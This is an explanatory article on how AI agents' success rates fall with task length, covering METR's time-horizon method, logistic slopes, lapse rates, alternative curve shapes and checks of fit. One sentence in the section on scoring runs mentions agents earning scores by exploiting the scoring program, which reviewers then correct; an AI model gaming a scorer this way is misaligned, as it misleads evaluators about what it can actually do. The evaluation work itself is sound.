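# Estimating how AI agents' success falls with task length: threshold, slope and lapse rate

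## What a success curve is and why one number does not describe it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task over many steps. Agents complete most short tasks and fail at most long ones. A success curve gives the probability that an agent completes a task as a function of task length. Task length is the measured or estimated time a skilled human needs to complete the task, not the time the agent takes.

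The best-known curves of this kind come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to each of a series of language models and reported the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, called the 50% time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

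One number per agent is easy to chart, but it leaves most of the curve unspecified. Two agents with the same horizon can differ widely in how fast success falls as tasks get longer (the slope) and in how often they fail tasks that should be easy (the lapse rate). Anyone deciding whether to give an agent a twenty-minute task, or a two-day one, needs to know both.

### Timing the humans

One task in METR's collection asks for a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, where the programmer has to infer the conversion rules from examples. To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and are asked to finish as fast as they can. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 56 minutes for this task.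 A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt counts for less. One of the paper's main authors later estimated, in a note for METR, that using an ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% longer.

The calculation leaves out failed human attempts. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 succeeded. METR ignores the rest on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with how long the task takes. For tasks with no usable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Such tasks made up 29% of METR's early-2026 suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. Errors in the human times carry over to the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated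 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A task's measured length also depends on whom METR times. Its contractors are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. So a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a competent person who is new to it, and may take ten minutes for someone who already knows the work.

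### What is in the task suites

METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 were varied software tasks from HCAST, which take between one minute and thirty hours. The remaining seven were research problems in machine learning engineering from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. In one nine-minute task in the suite, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must write code for graphics processors to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

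Long tasks were scarce from the start. In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. The new suite changed some models' horizons substantially. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in that release, which METR estimated at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

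In November 2026 METR published a further update, here called TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". TH2 includes new tasks with estimated human times far beyond those of the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The headline result is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays these figures from the news site The Information.

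### From runs to a curve

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, which METR scores as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a graded score, such as the speed of a program, and for these METR sets a pass mark at about the level of human performance. Each agent made about eight runs at each task for the 2025 paper, and six by 2026. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting the scoring program, and correct those scores.

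The runs are meant to estimate the success curve, which Nguyen and Fithian define as an average because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an agent. The curve's value at length t, written p(t), is the probability that the agent succeeds in one attempt at a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length in some population. They assume that p(t) falls strictly as t grows. Each success rate on the curve then corresponds to exactly one task length, so one can use the curve to find the success rate for a given length or the length for a given success rate.

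To draw the curve METR uses logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a measured quantity. It works on the log odds of success. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. The model of Kwa and colleagues makes the log odds a straight line in the logarithm of task length:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t)

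When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, the odds are even and p is one half. So h is the 50% horizon. The slope β is the amount by which the log odds fall for each unit of ln t, and a larger β means a steeper curve. Taking exponentials of both sides gives odds of (h/t)^β, and solving for p gives the success curve itself:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Evaluators often want the reverse, the task length at which an agent succeeds with some chosen probability p. Rearranging the last formula gives (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and from there

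p-horizon = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The bracket equals 1 only when p = 0.5, so this is the only success rate at which the slope, β, does not affect the answer. The bracket is 1/4 for p = 0.8 and 1/99 for p = 0.99, and the smaller it is, the more the answer depends on β.

Some tasks are so similar that an agent that solves one will probably solve the others. METR groups such tasks into families, 79 of them in TH1.1, and weights each task in the regression by one over the square root of its family's size, so that a large family cannot dominate the fit. To compute confidence intervals, it resamples the data thousands of times, drawing first families, then tasks within them, then runs, and refits the curve each time.

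Up to and including TH1.1, METR fitted a separate h and β for each agent and reported two horizons, at 50% and at 80%. METR's page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also plots each agent's curve over the success rates on individual tasks. The November post still reports time horizons, and Kinniment and colleagues devote one appendix to estimating task difficulty and another to diagnostics of the horizon.

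### What a 50% horizon means

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent might finish a four-hour task in one hour. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

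The "50%" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent solves half of all four-hour tasks every time and never solves the other half, or that it has an even chance at each of them. METR's data on GPT-5 lie between the two. The model's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes under TH1.0, and on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The success curve averages over all of these tasks, so the chance of success on a particular one may be close to zero or close to one, and the curve alone cannot show which.

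The success curve also depends on the kind of work. The tasks in TH1.0 and TH1.1 are self-contained pieces of software, machine learning and security work that a program can score. When METR measured horizons for operating a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Success on that sort of task may also fall with length, but the rate of decline cannot be inferred from the software curve.

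Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so a 50% horizon of four hours does not justify delegating every task shorter than four hours. How much shorter the tasks must be depends on the slope.

### Two agents with the same horizon

Take two agents that both have a 50% horizon of four hours. The shallow agent has β = 0.6 and the steep agent has β = 1.2. An evaluator who tested them only on four-hour tasks would find no difference between them. The success formula gives the following at other lengths:

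| Task length | Shallow agent (β = 0.6) | Steep agent (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 16% |
| 40 hours | 20% | 6% |

The steep agent succeeds more often on tasks under four hours, and the shallow agent on longer ones. At 15 minutes, the shallow agent fails about one task in six and the steep agent about one in thirty. On tasks that take a full working week, the shallow agent succeeds more than three times as often as the steep one. Neither agent is more capable in general. The steep agent is the better choice for somebody with many short tasks and no time to check the results. Somebody with a few very long problems may do better with the shallow agent if they can easily recognise a correct solution and are willing to tolerate failures.

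The horizons differ more than the success rates do. The 80% horizon is 240 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 24 minutes, for the shallow agent and 240 × (1/4)^(1/1.2), or about 76 minutes, for the steep one. The 99% horizons are about 7 seconds and 5 minutes, a ratio of more than 40, although a chart of 50% horizons would show the two agents as a single point.

Those 99% figures are extrapolations from a formula that may not hold far from the region where the evidence is good, so they should not be read as predictions. METR declines to publish 99% horizons for this reason. According to the METR note, measuring them would require roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with well under 1% of them broken or unfairly scored. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

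### Recovering the slope from published horizons

METR's charts show horizons and not slopes, but anyone with an agent's 50% and 80% horizons can work the slope out. The p-horizon formula gives h80 = h50 × (1/4)^(1/β). Dividing, taking logarithms and solving for β yields

β = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80)

The shallow agent's horizons are 240 and 24 minutes, so the ratio is 10, its logarithm is about 2.30, and β is 0.60. Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A ratio of four gives β = 1.0 and a ratio of six gives β = 0.77, so these models fall between the two imaginary agents. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fit that restrains extreme parameter values, so horizons it published earlier may not match later ones.

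This recovers only METR's fitted β. METR computes both horizons from the regression's two parameters, so the 80% horizon is the slope in another form, not a separate observation of how the agent does on easier tasks. As the METR note points out, an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on hard tasks. Suppose a new version of the steep agent does better on day-long tasks and exactly as well as before on short ones. The fitted curve has to flatten to pass nearer the new results. If h goes from 4 to 4.5 hours and β from 1.2 to 1.0, the 80% horizon drops from 76 to 68 minutes, even though the agent has not got worse at tasks of any length.

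Slopes from different papers may also be in different units. The β used so far belongs to the natural logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's model with the logarithm to base 2, as log odds = α − β₂ log₂ t, and there β₂ is the fall in log odds each time the task length doubles. The horizon is the same either way (in their notation it is 2^(α/β₂)), but the slopes are not. Since log₂ t equals ln t divided by ln 2,

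β₂ = β × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 β, and β ≈ 1.44 β₂

The shallow agent's slope of 0.6 per natural-log unit is therefore 0.42 per doubling, and the steep agent's 1.2 is 0.83. Each doubling of task length multiplies the shallow agent's odds of success by 0.66 and the steep agent's by 0.44. Confusing the two units can halve the reported 80% horizon. For example, an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, but someone who mistook that 0.6 for a natural-log slope would report 24 minutes.

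### The four parameters of a psychometric function

Researchers on perception have fitted curves of this sort for about a century. In a typical experiment an observer sees two displays, one of which contains a faint pattern, and has to say which. The experimenter varies the contrast of the pattern and counts correct answers. Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions*, a guide that accompanies software for such fits, works through a case with 100 trials at each of five contrasts. At the faintest the observer is right 58 times, and at the strongest, which has sixteen times the contrast, 95 times. The curve through such points is a psychometric function, and its standard form has four parameters:

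ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

F is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and represents the sensory mechanism. Its threshold, α, sets its location, and β is its slope. The other two parameters describe performance that the senses don't determine. The guess rate γ is the floor of the curve. With two displays to choose from, an observer who sees nothing is still right half the time, so γ is 0.5. The lapse rate λ lowers the ceiling, because people sometimes blink or press the wrong key even when the pattern is obvious. The Palamedes example allows for this by fixing λ at 0.01.

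For agents the curve runs the other way, since success falls with task length where an observer's accuracy rises with contrast. With the logistic form from above as F, it becomes

p(t) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the threshold and β the slope, as before. The guess rate is the success rate that would remain however long the task became. It is close to zero for most of METR's tasks, because an agent can't produce a working trading program by guessing. The exceptions are short tasks, such as choosing one file name out of four, where a random choice is right a quarter of the time. The lapse rate λ is the failure rate that remains however short the task is, so with no guessing, success never exceeds 1 − λ. Lapses occur when an agent misreads the required output format or gives up on a task well within its ability, or when a scoring program rejects correct work.

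The word "threshold" means different things in the two fields. The Palamedes guide fits its data with several versions of F, and the estimated threshold is a contrast of 0.059 in one and 0.040 in another, although the fitted curves are identical, because the first version places the threshold where F reaches 63% and the second where F reaches 50%. Even on the second convention, the observer is right about 75% of the time at threshold, halfway between the floor and the ceiling. METR's 50% horizon is the task length at which success itself falls to 50%. For an agent, the two 50% definitions agree if γ and λ are both zero. With a lapse rate of 5% and no guessing, an agent with a shallow curve whose midpoint is at four hours drops below 50% success at about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

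METR's regression has neither a γ nor a λ. The METR note gives three practical reasons. The team wanted a method that readers could easily follow, it had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, and reproducing the analysis already takes some 300,000 fits. The note recommends a more flexible curve for benchmarks large enough to measure high success rates. If an agent fails one easy task in twenty for reasons unrelated to length, the two-parameter fit can only represent those failures as a flatter slope, a shorter horizon, or both.

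## Choosing the shape of the curve

METR's logistic formula makes the two ends of the curve symmetric. On tasks much shorter than the horizon, an agent's failure rate is about (t/h)^β, and on tasks much longer, its success rate is about (h/t)^β. If β = 1, for example, an agent that fails 9% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon would also complete 9% of tasks ten times its horizon. Nothing known about agents requires this symmetry. Because β sets the shape of both ends, results on day-long tasks also change the prediction for one-minute tasks. Other curves avoid one or both of these features, and the choice of curve matters much more at some success rates than at others.

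### Very short and very long tasks

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. With h as the 50% horizon, it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

where k sets the steepness. On very short tasks it behaves much like the logistic, with a failure rate that shrinks as a power of task length. On very long tasks, success falls away far faster, so an agent that follows a Weibull curve has almost no chance at tasks many times its horizon.

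The Cauchy curve is symmetrical, like the logistic, but has much thicker tails:

p = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(c ln(t/h))

Here c sets the steepness. The success rate approaches 100% and 0% so slowly that even trivial tasks have a noticeable failure rate and very long tasks a noticeable success rate.

Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon, and choose k and c so that all three curves are as steep at four hours as a logistic with β = 1. They then give these success rates:

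| Task length | Logistic | Weibull | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.6% | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 77% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 15% | 24% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 2.6% | 16% |

At one hour, the success rates predicted by the logistic, Weibull and Cauchy curves are within four percentage points of each other. Distinguishing the logistic from the Cauchy at that length would take about a thousand independent one-hour tasks, but METR's TH1.1 suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths. At one minute, a few dozen well-made tasks might be enough. The 80% horizons are tolerably close, at 60 minutes for the logistic, 50 for the Weibull and 42 for the Cauchy. The 99% horizons are about two and a half minutes for the logistic, 41 seconds for the Weibull and less than a trillionth of a second for the Cauchy, so an agent that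 follows the Cauchy curve has no 99% horizon in practice.

Some methods don't assume a formula for the curve. A monotone spline joins short polynomial pieces into a smooth curve that never rises. Isotonic regression requires only that success never rise with task length. Where longer tasks happen to show a higher success rate than shorter ones, it pools the two groups. Local regression, often known as LOESS, doesn't have this requirement. At each task length it fits a straight line to the nearby tasks, giving the nearest ones the most weight, so the curve can rise in places and can cross 50% several times or never. With all these methods, results on very long tasks have little or no effect on the curve at short ones, but the methods offer no basis for predictions beyond the shortest and longest tasks in the suite.

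### Barry's comparison

How much this matters depends on the agent. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026), Alexander Barry fitted the standard logistic curve and eleven alternatives to the TH1.1 data. The alternatives include the Weibull, the Cauchy, the monotone spline, isotonic regression, LOESS, a rolling average over all tasks within a factor of two in length, a logistic with one slope for all agents, and a logistic with a ceiling just below 100%. Another variant lets repeated attempts at the same task share a success rate that differs somewhat from the curve, instead of treating them as independent.

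The last two alternatives keep the logistic and Cauchy formulas but fit them by least squares instead of maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the parameters that make the observed results most probable, and it heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent fails, the penalty is −ln(0.001), or 6.9, which is ten times the penalty for a failure when the curve predicts 50%. Under squared error, it is only four times as large. A least-squares fit is therefore less affected by a few surprising failures on easy tasks.

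Barry concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was then the longest METR had measured. That horizon is close to the end of the suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours, so there was little data to fix the model's curve for long tasks. Reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in its 50% horizon and about 2 in its 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Estimates for other agents generally changed less.

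The choice of formula accounts for only part of this. The individual estimates can be worked out from a table of noise corrections in the same note. Replacing the logistic with a Weibull lowers the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 11 and leaves the 80% horizon at 70 minutes, give or take a couple. Keeping the logistic but using a common slope lowers the 50% horizon to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises the 80% horizon to about 96 minutes. So for this agent, how the slope is estimated matters more than whether the curve is logistic or Weibull.

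Both effects are small beside the uncertainty from having few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for the same model's 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve. The choice of tasks also changed the estimate more than any of the alternative curves did. When Barry left out the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the research problems in RE-Bench, where the model did especially well.

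Barry used cross-validation to see which curve predicts best. For each pair of an agent and a task family, the procedure removes all of that agent's runs on the family, refits the curve to the remaining data, and predicts the agent's success on each missing task. It scores the predictions by squared error and, separately, by log likelihood, then combines the scores using the same family weights as the main fit. Removing one task at a time would have made the test too easy, because a near-copy of the missing task could remain in the data.

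The logistic with a common slope had the best score on both measures. LOESS, the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions came next, with about equal scores. Held-out prediction therefore gives a reason to stop estimating a separate slope for each agent, but hardly any reason to prefer a logistic to a Weibull. The weak preference between those two is unsurprising because, as the table above shows, they disagree most at lengths where the suite has few tasks.

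### One shape for all agents

A flexible curve has trouble when it must learn its shape from a single agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian avoid this by estimating one shape from all the agents together. They use the results of 26 AIs on the TH1.1 tasks, and they take the common-slope logistic as the baseline to beat. Their first model replaces the logarithm of task length with a function f that they estimate from the data:

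log odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each agent has its own ability α, but all agents share β and f. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AIs. It is a monotone spline with four interior knots, the points where its pieces join. If f were a straight line, the model would reduce to the baseline. Barry's spline had fifteen knots and was fitted separately to each agent, which probably explains why it did not beat the simpler curves.

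Their second model comes from item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each task's difficulty equals f(log₂ t) plus one random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. The agent's log odds of success are α minus β times that difficulty. The model also allows an agent's repeated runs on the same task to have similar outcomes. Averaging the success probability over the range of difficulties that tasks of a given length can have gives the success curve.

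Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on twelve metrics, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. The common-slope baseline beat METR's separate slopes on eleven of the twelve, and both new models beat the baseline on all twelve. Much of the gain comes from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The evidence for the new shape is good for the collection of agents as a whole but weak for any one frontier model, because the improvement for most individual agents is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the three curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents.

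The estimated f is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for these agents than two-minute tasks. On METR's chart, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases, but the fitted f implies that the first is much easier. For some of the agents in the flat region, the new 50% horizons lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

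### Why one slope cannot describe a curve with a flat stretch

In the spline model, the rate at which log odds fall at any task length is β multiplied by the steepness of f there. A straight f has the same steepness everywhere, so β alone describes the curve. Where f is flat, the local slope is close to zero whatever β is.

A flat stretch in the curve can greatly shorten the 90% horizon without changing the 50% or 80% horizon. In an idealised case, an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a natural-log slope of 1 at all task lengths except from 2 to 30 minutes, where its curve is flat. It succeeds 89% of the time at 30 minutes, as the ordinary logistic would predict, and still 89% of the time at 2 minutes, where the logistic would give 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons are 4 hours and 1 hour on both curves. The 90% horizon is 27 minutes under the logistic but 1 minute 47 seconds on the curve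 with the flat stretch, because success stays at 89% until tasks are shorter than 2 minutes.

Fitting a two-parameter logistic to this agent would give a slope between 0 and 1 that is wrong for both parts of the curve. The slope would also depend on the choice of tasks. Adding fifty more ten-minute tasks to the suite would flatten the fitted curve even if the agent stayed the same. For the same reason, two agents that respond identically to task difficulty can have different fitted slopes if one agent's horizon falls inside the stretch and the other's is far above it.

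A 50% horizon is also unstable when it falls inside a flat stretch of the curve. If the local slope is 0.1, improving by only about six percentage points on tasks of 3 to 30 minutes moves the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes. At a slope of 1, the next tenfold increase would require the agent to improve from 9% to 50% on five-hour tasks.

The stretch may be peculiar to the tasks METR collected at those lengths, rather than true of software work in general. It also has little effect on the overall ranking of agents. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities α from their item-response model and compared them with METR's published horizons, and the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Each α depends on an agent's results across the whole suite, so one odd region barely changes it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's straight-line fit may be measuring general ability on these tasks, even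 where it poorly estimates the task length at which success is 50%.

### The Bradley–Terry argument for a logistic curve

The logistic is a convenient default in statistics, but Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* also gives an argument for it based on how tasks might work. The argument is named after the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which each player has a strength and a player's odds of winning are the ratio of their strength to their opponent's.

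A long task has more steps than a short one, so it is more likely to include a very hard step. Hilton supposes that the hardest step decides the outcome. Give each task a number n_T and each agent a number n_M. Draw n_T random numbers for the task, representing the difficulty of its steps, and n_M random numbers from the same distribution for the agent. The agent succeeds if its largest number is greater than the task's largest. Any of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the largest of all, so the probability that it belongs to the agent is

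p = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to task length, this becomes 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1. The argument therefore predicts both the logistic form and the same slope, β = 1, for every agent.

Hilton checked the prediction by running METR's original code. The slopes of fourteen models, in natural-log units, ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, and twelve were below 1. Hilton attributes the shortfall to errors in the measured task lengths, which flatten a fitted curve. METR's regularization mistake, since corrected, probably contributed because it also flattened the curves. The same code gave a slope of 0.56 for human attempts, which fits the prediction less well.

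The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed a rival model in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure throughout a task, replied that comparing two maximum values is an odd way to picture work. Ord finds it more natural to assume that the agent faces the steps one after another, each with its own chance of success, and must succeed at all of them. In the essay, Hilton accepts part of this criticism, since an agent can also fail at a step that is not the hardest, but objects that the constant-risk model likewise omits something, namely an agent's ability to recover from small errors. Ord regards that model as a first approximation for others to improve on.

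The flat stretch fits poorly with the assumption that n_T is proportional to task length, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on that assumption. Even if n_T rises irregularly with length, success is still a logistic function of ln n_M − ln n_T. This has the same form as Nguyen and Fithian's first model, with ln n_T replacing β f(log₂ t). So the Bradley–Terry account supports a logistic relation between success and difficulty, but we need data to tell whether difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time.

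### How to check a fit

The simplest check is to group tasks by length and plot each group's success rate beside the curve. Nguyen and Fithian use groups that each span a factor of four in task length, centred on 1, 4, 16 minutes and so on. For several agents of GPT-4's generation, the plotted rates level off at intermediate task lengths, while the straight-line fit continues downward through them.

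Error bars on such a plot can be too narrow if they treat repeated runs of the same task as independent. Suppose a group has 20 tasks with eight runs each and a success rate of 50%. Treating the 160 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 8 percentage points either way. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, there are only 20 independent observations, and the interval is 22 points either way. A gap between the curve and the data that looks too large to be chance with the narrow bars may be well within chance with the wider ones.

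Psychophysicists often go further and calculate the deviance, a measure of how much worse the curve fits than a model that gives each stimulus level its own success rate. For tasks, with n runs, an observed success rate y and a predicted rate p on each, the formula is

D = 2 Σ n [y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p))]

To judge whether D is too large, they simulate many data sets from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one, and calculate D each time. If only 1% of the simulated values are at least as large as the D from the real data, the curve is probably wrong.

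This test would reject almost any curve if applied directly to agents. In a perception experiment, every trial at a given contrast presents much the same stimulus, but two tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. If the curve predicts 50% on some task and the agent succeeds in all eight runs, that task adds 11 to the deviance, compared with an average of about 1.1 if the runs were independent at 50%. Such results are common. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of agent–task pairs should have the same outcome in every run under the baseline model, whereas 83% do. A large deviance might therefore mean only that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, even though the curve correctly describes their average. A fairer test would simulate data from a model that includes variation between tasks and correlation between runs, such as Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model.

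Held-out scores avoid the problem, because a correct average curve still predicts better than an incorrect one. The evaluator should leave out whole families, as both studies did, and choose a score that suits the horizon of interest. For example, Nguyen and Fithian's metric for the 80% horizon gives a penalty of 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon, and 0.2 for each success on a longer task. An estimate that is too long puts more failures below the horizon, and one that is too short leaves more successes above it, so both errors tend to raise the total penalty. One of the four scoring rules averages this metric over success rates from 75% to 85% to reduce noise. Plotting the score for every success rate from 0 to 100% gives a Murphy diagram, which shows the success rates at which one curve is better than another. The baseline was worse than the new models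 at nearly all success rates above 40%.

Another useful graph plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time. If the points follow a straight, sloping band, one slope is a reasonable summary. Where the band is level, task length does little to predict success. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could also become unusually flat or steep beyond the longest tasks in TH1.1, and that tests of a straight-line model would not reveal this. Their warning applies to the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update, where Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and the horizon diagnostics.

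### Which curve for which purpose

A logistic with a common slope is a sound choice for estimating a 50% horizon with plenty of tasks on both sides. It had the best held-out scores in Barry's comparison, and any reasonable curve has to pass through the same cluster of results. A rolling average is a quick check, since a large disagreement with it suggests a problem in the data or the fit. If the horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks, the shared spline is better. Near the upper end of the suite, no formula can make up for the lack of longer tasks, so it is better to publish the range of estimates from several curves alongside the confidence interval.

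Estimating an 80% horizon takes more care, because the logistic can get it wrong while fitting the 50% point well. The estimate should depend mainly on how the agent does on tasks near the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 those were tasks of an hour or two, well short of the lengths where the suite is sparse, so local regression or a least-squares fit can estimate the horizon with little influence from the day-long tasks. Where these differ from the logistic by a factor of two, the local estimate deserves more trust, provided it draws on many task families.

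The choice of formula largely determines the estimated 99% horizon. METR's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they grow at similar rates whenever β stays roughly constant. METR cites the similarity of these two trends as a reason to expect horizons at high reliability to grow at much the same pace. But the similarity shows only that fitted slopes have not changed much over time, and it is no evidence that the formula holds where agents almost always succeed. Anyone who needs a 99% horizon has to run enough short, carefully checked tasks to count the failures directly.

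## Failures on easy tasks and the lapse rate

An agent that can finish day-long programming tasks still fails some tasks that take a person two minutes. A few of these failures can change METR's fitted curve a lot, because the logistic formula predicts near-certain success on such tasks. Psychophysicists have the same problem when an observer blinks and misses a stimulus, and they have disagreed for more than a decade about how to handle it.

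### How three failures flatten a curve

In a maximum likelihood fit, a failure on a task where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log likelihood by 6.9, as much as nearly seven thousand successes at 0.001 each. With a lapse rate of 2%, the curve predicts 0.98 × 0.999, or 97.9%, for the same task. A failure then lowers the log likelihood by only about 3.9, but each success lowers it by 0.021 instead of 0.001. Over many such tasks, the 2% lapse rate fits better if the agent fails more than about one run in 150.

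Without a lapse rate, the model can reduce the penalty only by predicting less success on easy tasks, and β controls that prediction along with all the others. Take the steep agent from the earlier example, with a four-hour horizon and β = 1.2. Suppose an evaluator runs it independently 100 times at each of six task lengths and gets about the expected number of successes: 100 at one minute, 99 at 4 minutes, 97 at 15 minutes, 84 at one hour, 50 at four hours and 16 at sixteen hours. The logistic fit gives a slope of 1.21 and an 80% horizon of 76 minutes.

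If three of the one-minute successes become failures, they add about 20 units to the penalty under the old curve. Refitting lowers β to 1.06, which raises the predicted failure rate at one minute from 0.13% to 0.31% and reduces the penalty for the three failures by 2.5 units. The flatter curve fits the other groups worse, adding about 1.2 units, so the net improvement is small. The 80% horizon drops to 64 minutes, although the agent's results on tasks of four minutes or more are unchanged. If the fit includes a 1% lapse rate, the slope returns to 1.25 and the 80% horizon to 79 minutes, and the total penalty is 3.9 units lower than for the flatter curve.

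The three failures hardly change the 50% horizon in this example because the long tasks constrain the estimate. Without tasks that long, the horizon would change a lot. The table gives the fit with the three failures for the full suite and two shorter versions. Without the failures, all three suites give a slope of about 1.2, a 50% horizon of about four hours and an 80% horizon of about 75 minutes.

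| Longest tasks in the suite | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1.06 | 4 hours | 64 minutes |
| 4 hours | 0.96 | 4 hours 38 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.67 | 16 hours | 2 hours |

In the bottom row, failing three trivial tasks quadruples the agent's estimated 50% horizon. That suite has no tasks hard enough to rule out a flat curve, so the estimate for long tasks is extrapolated from the slope.

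### Wichmann and Hill's simulations

Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill, then vision researchers at Oxford, described this distortion in 2001. In their example, an observer has almost finished six blocks of 50 trials, with no mistakes in the easiest block. On the last trial the observer blinks, has to guess, and guesses wrong. That one error cuts the fitted slope at threshold from 1.05 to 0.56. If the fit can also adjust the lapse rate λ, it estimates λ at 1.4% and the slope at 1.06, almost the same as before the blink.

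To see how much this matters in ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated an observer with a known threshold and slope. They varied the true lapse rate from 0 to 5% and the number of trials from 120 to 960, and they tried seven arrangements of six stimulus strengths. They fitted 672,000 simulated data sets, half with λ fixed at zero and half with λ free to vary from 0 to 6%.

With λ fixed at zero, the typical estimate of the slope was up to 30% too low. The error was largest in the arrangements that included very easy stimuli, where the curve predicts near-certain success. Adding trials left the bias unchanged but narrowed the confidence intervals, so the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. An evaluator who fits a curve without a lapse rate can likewise become more confident in a wrong slope by adding runs.

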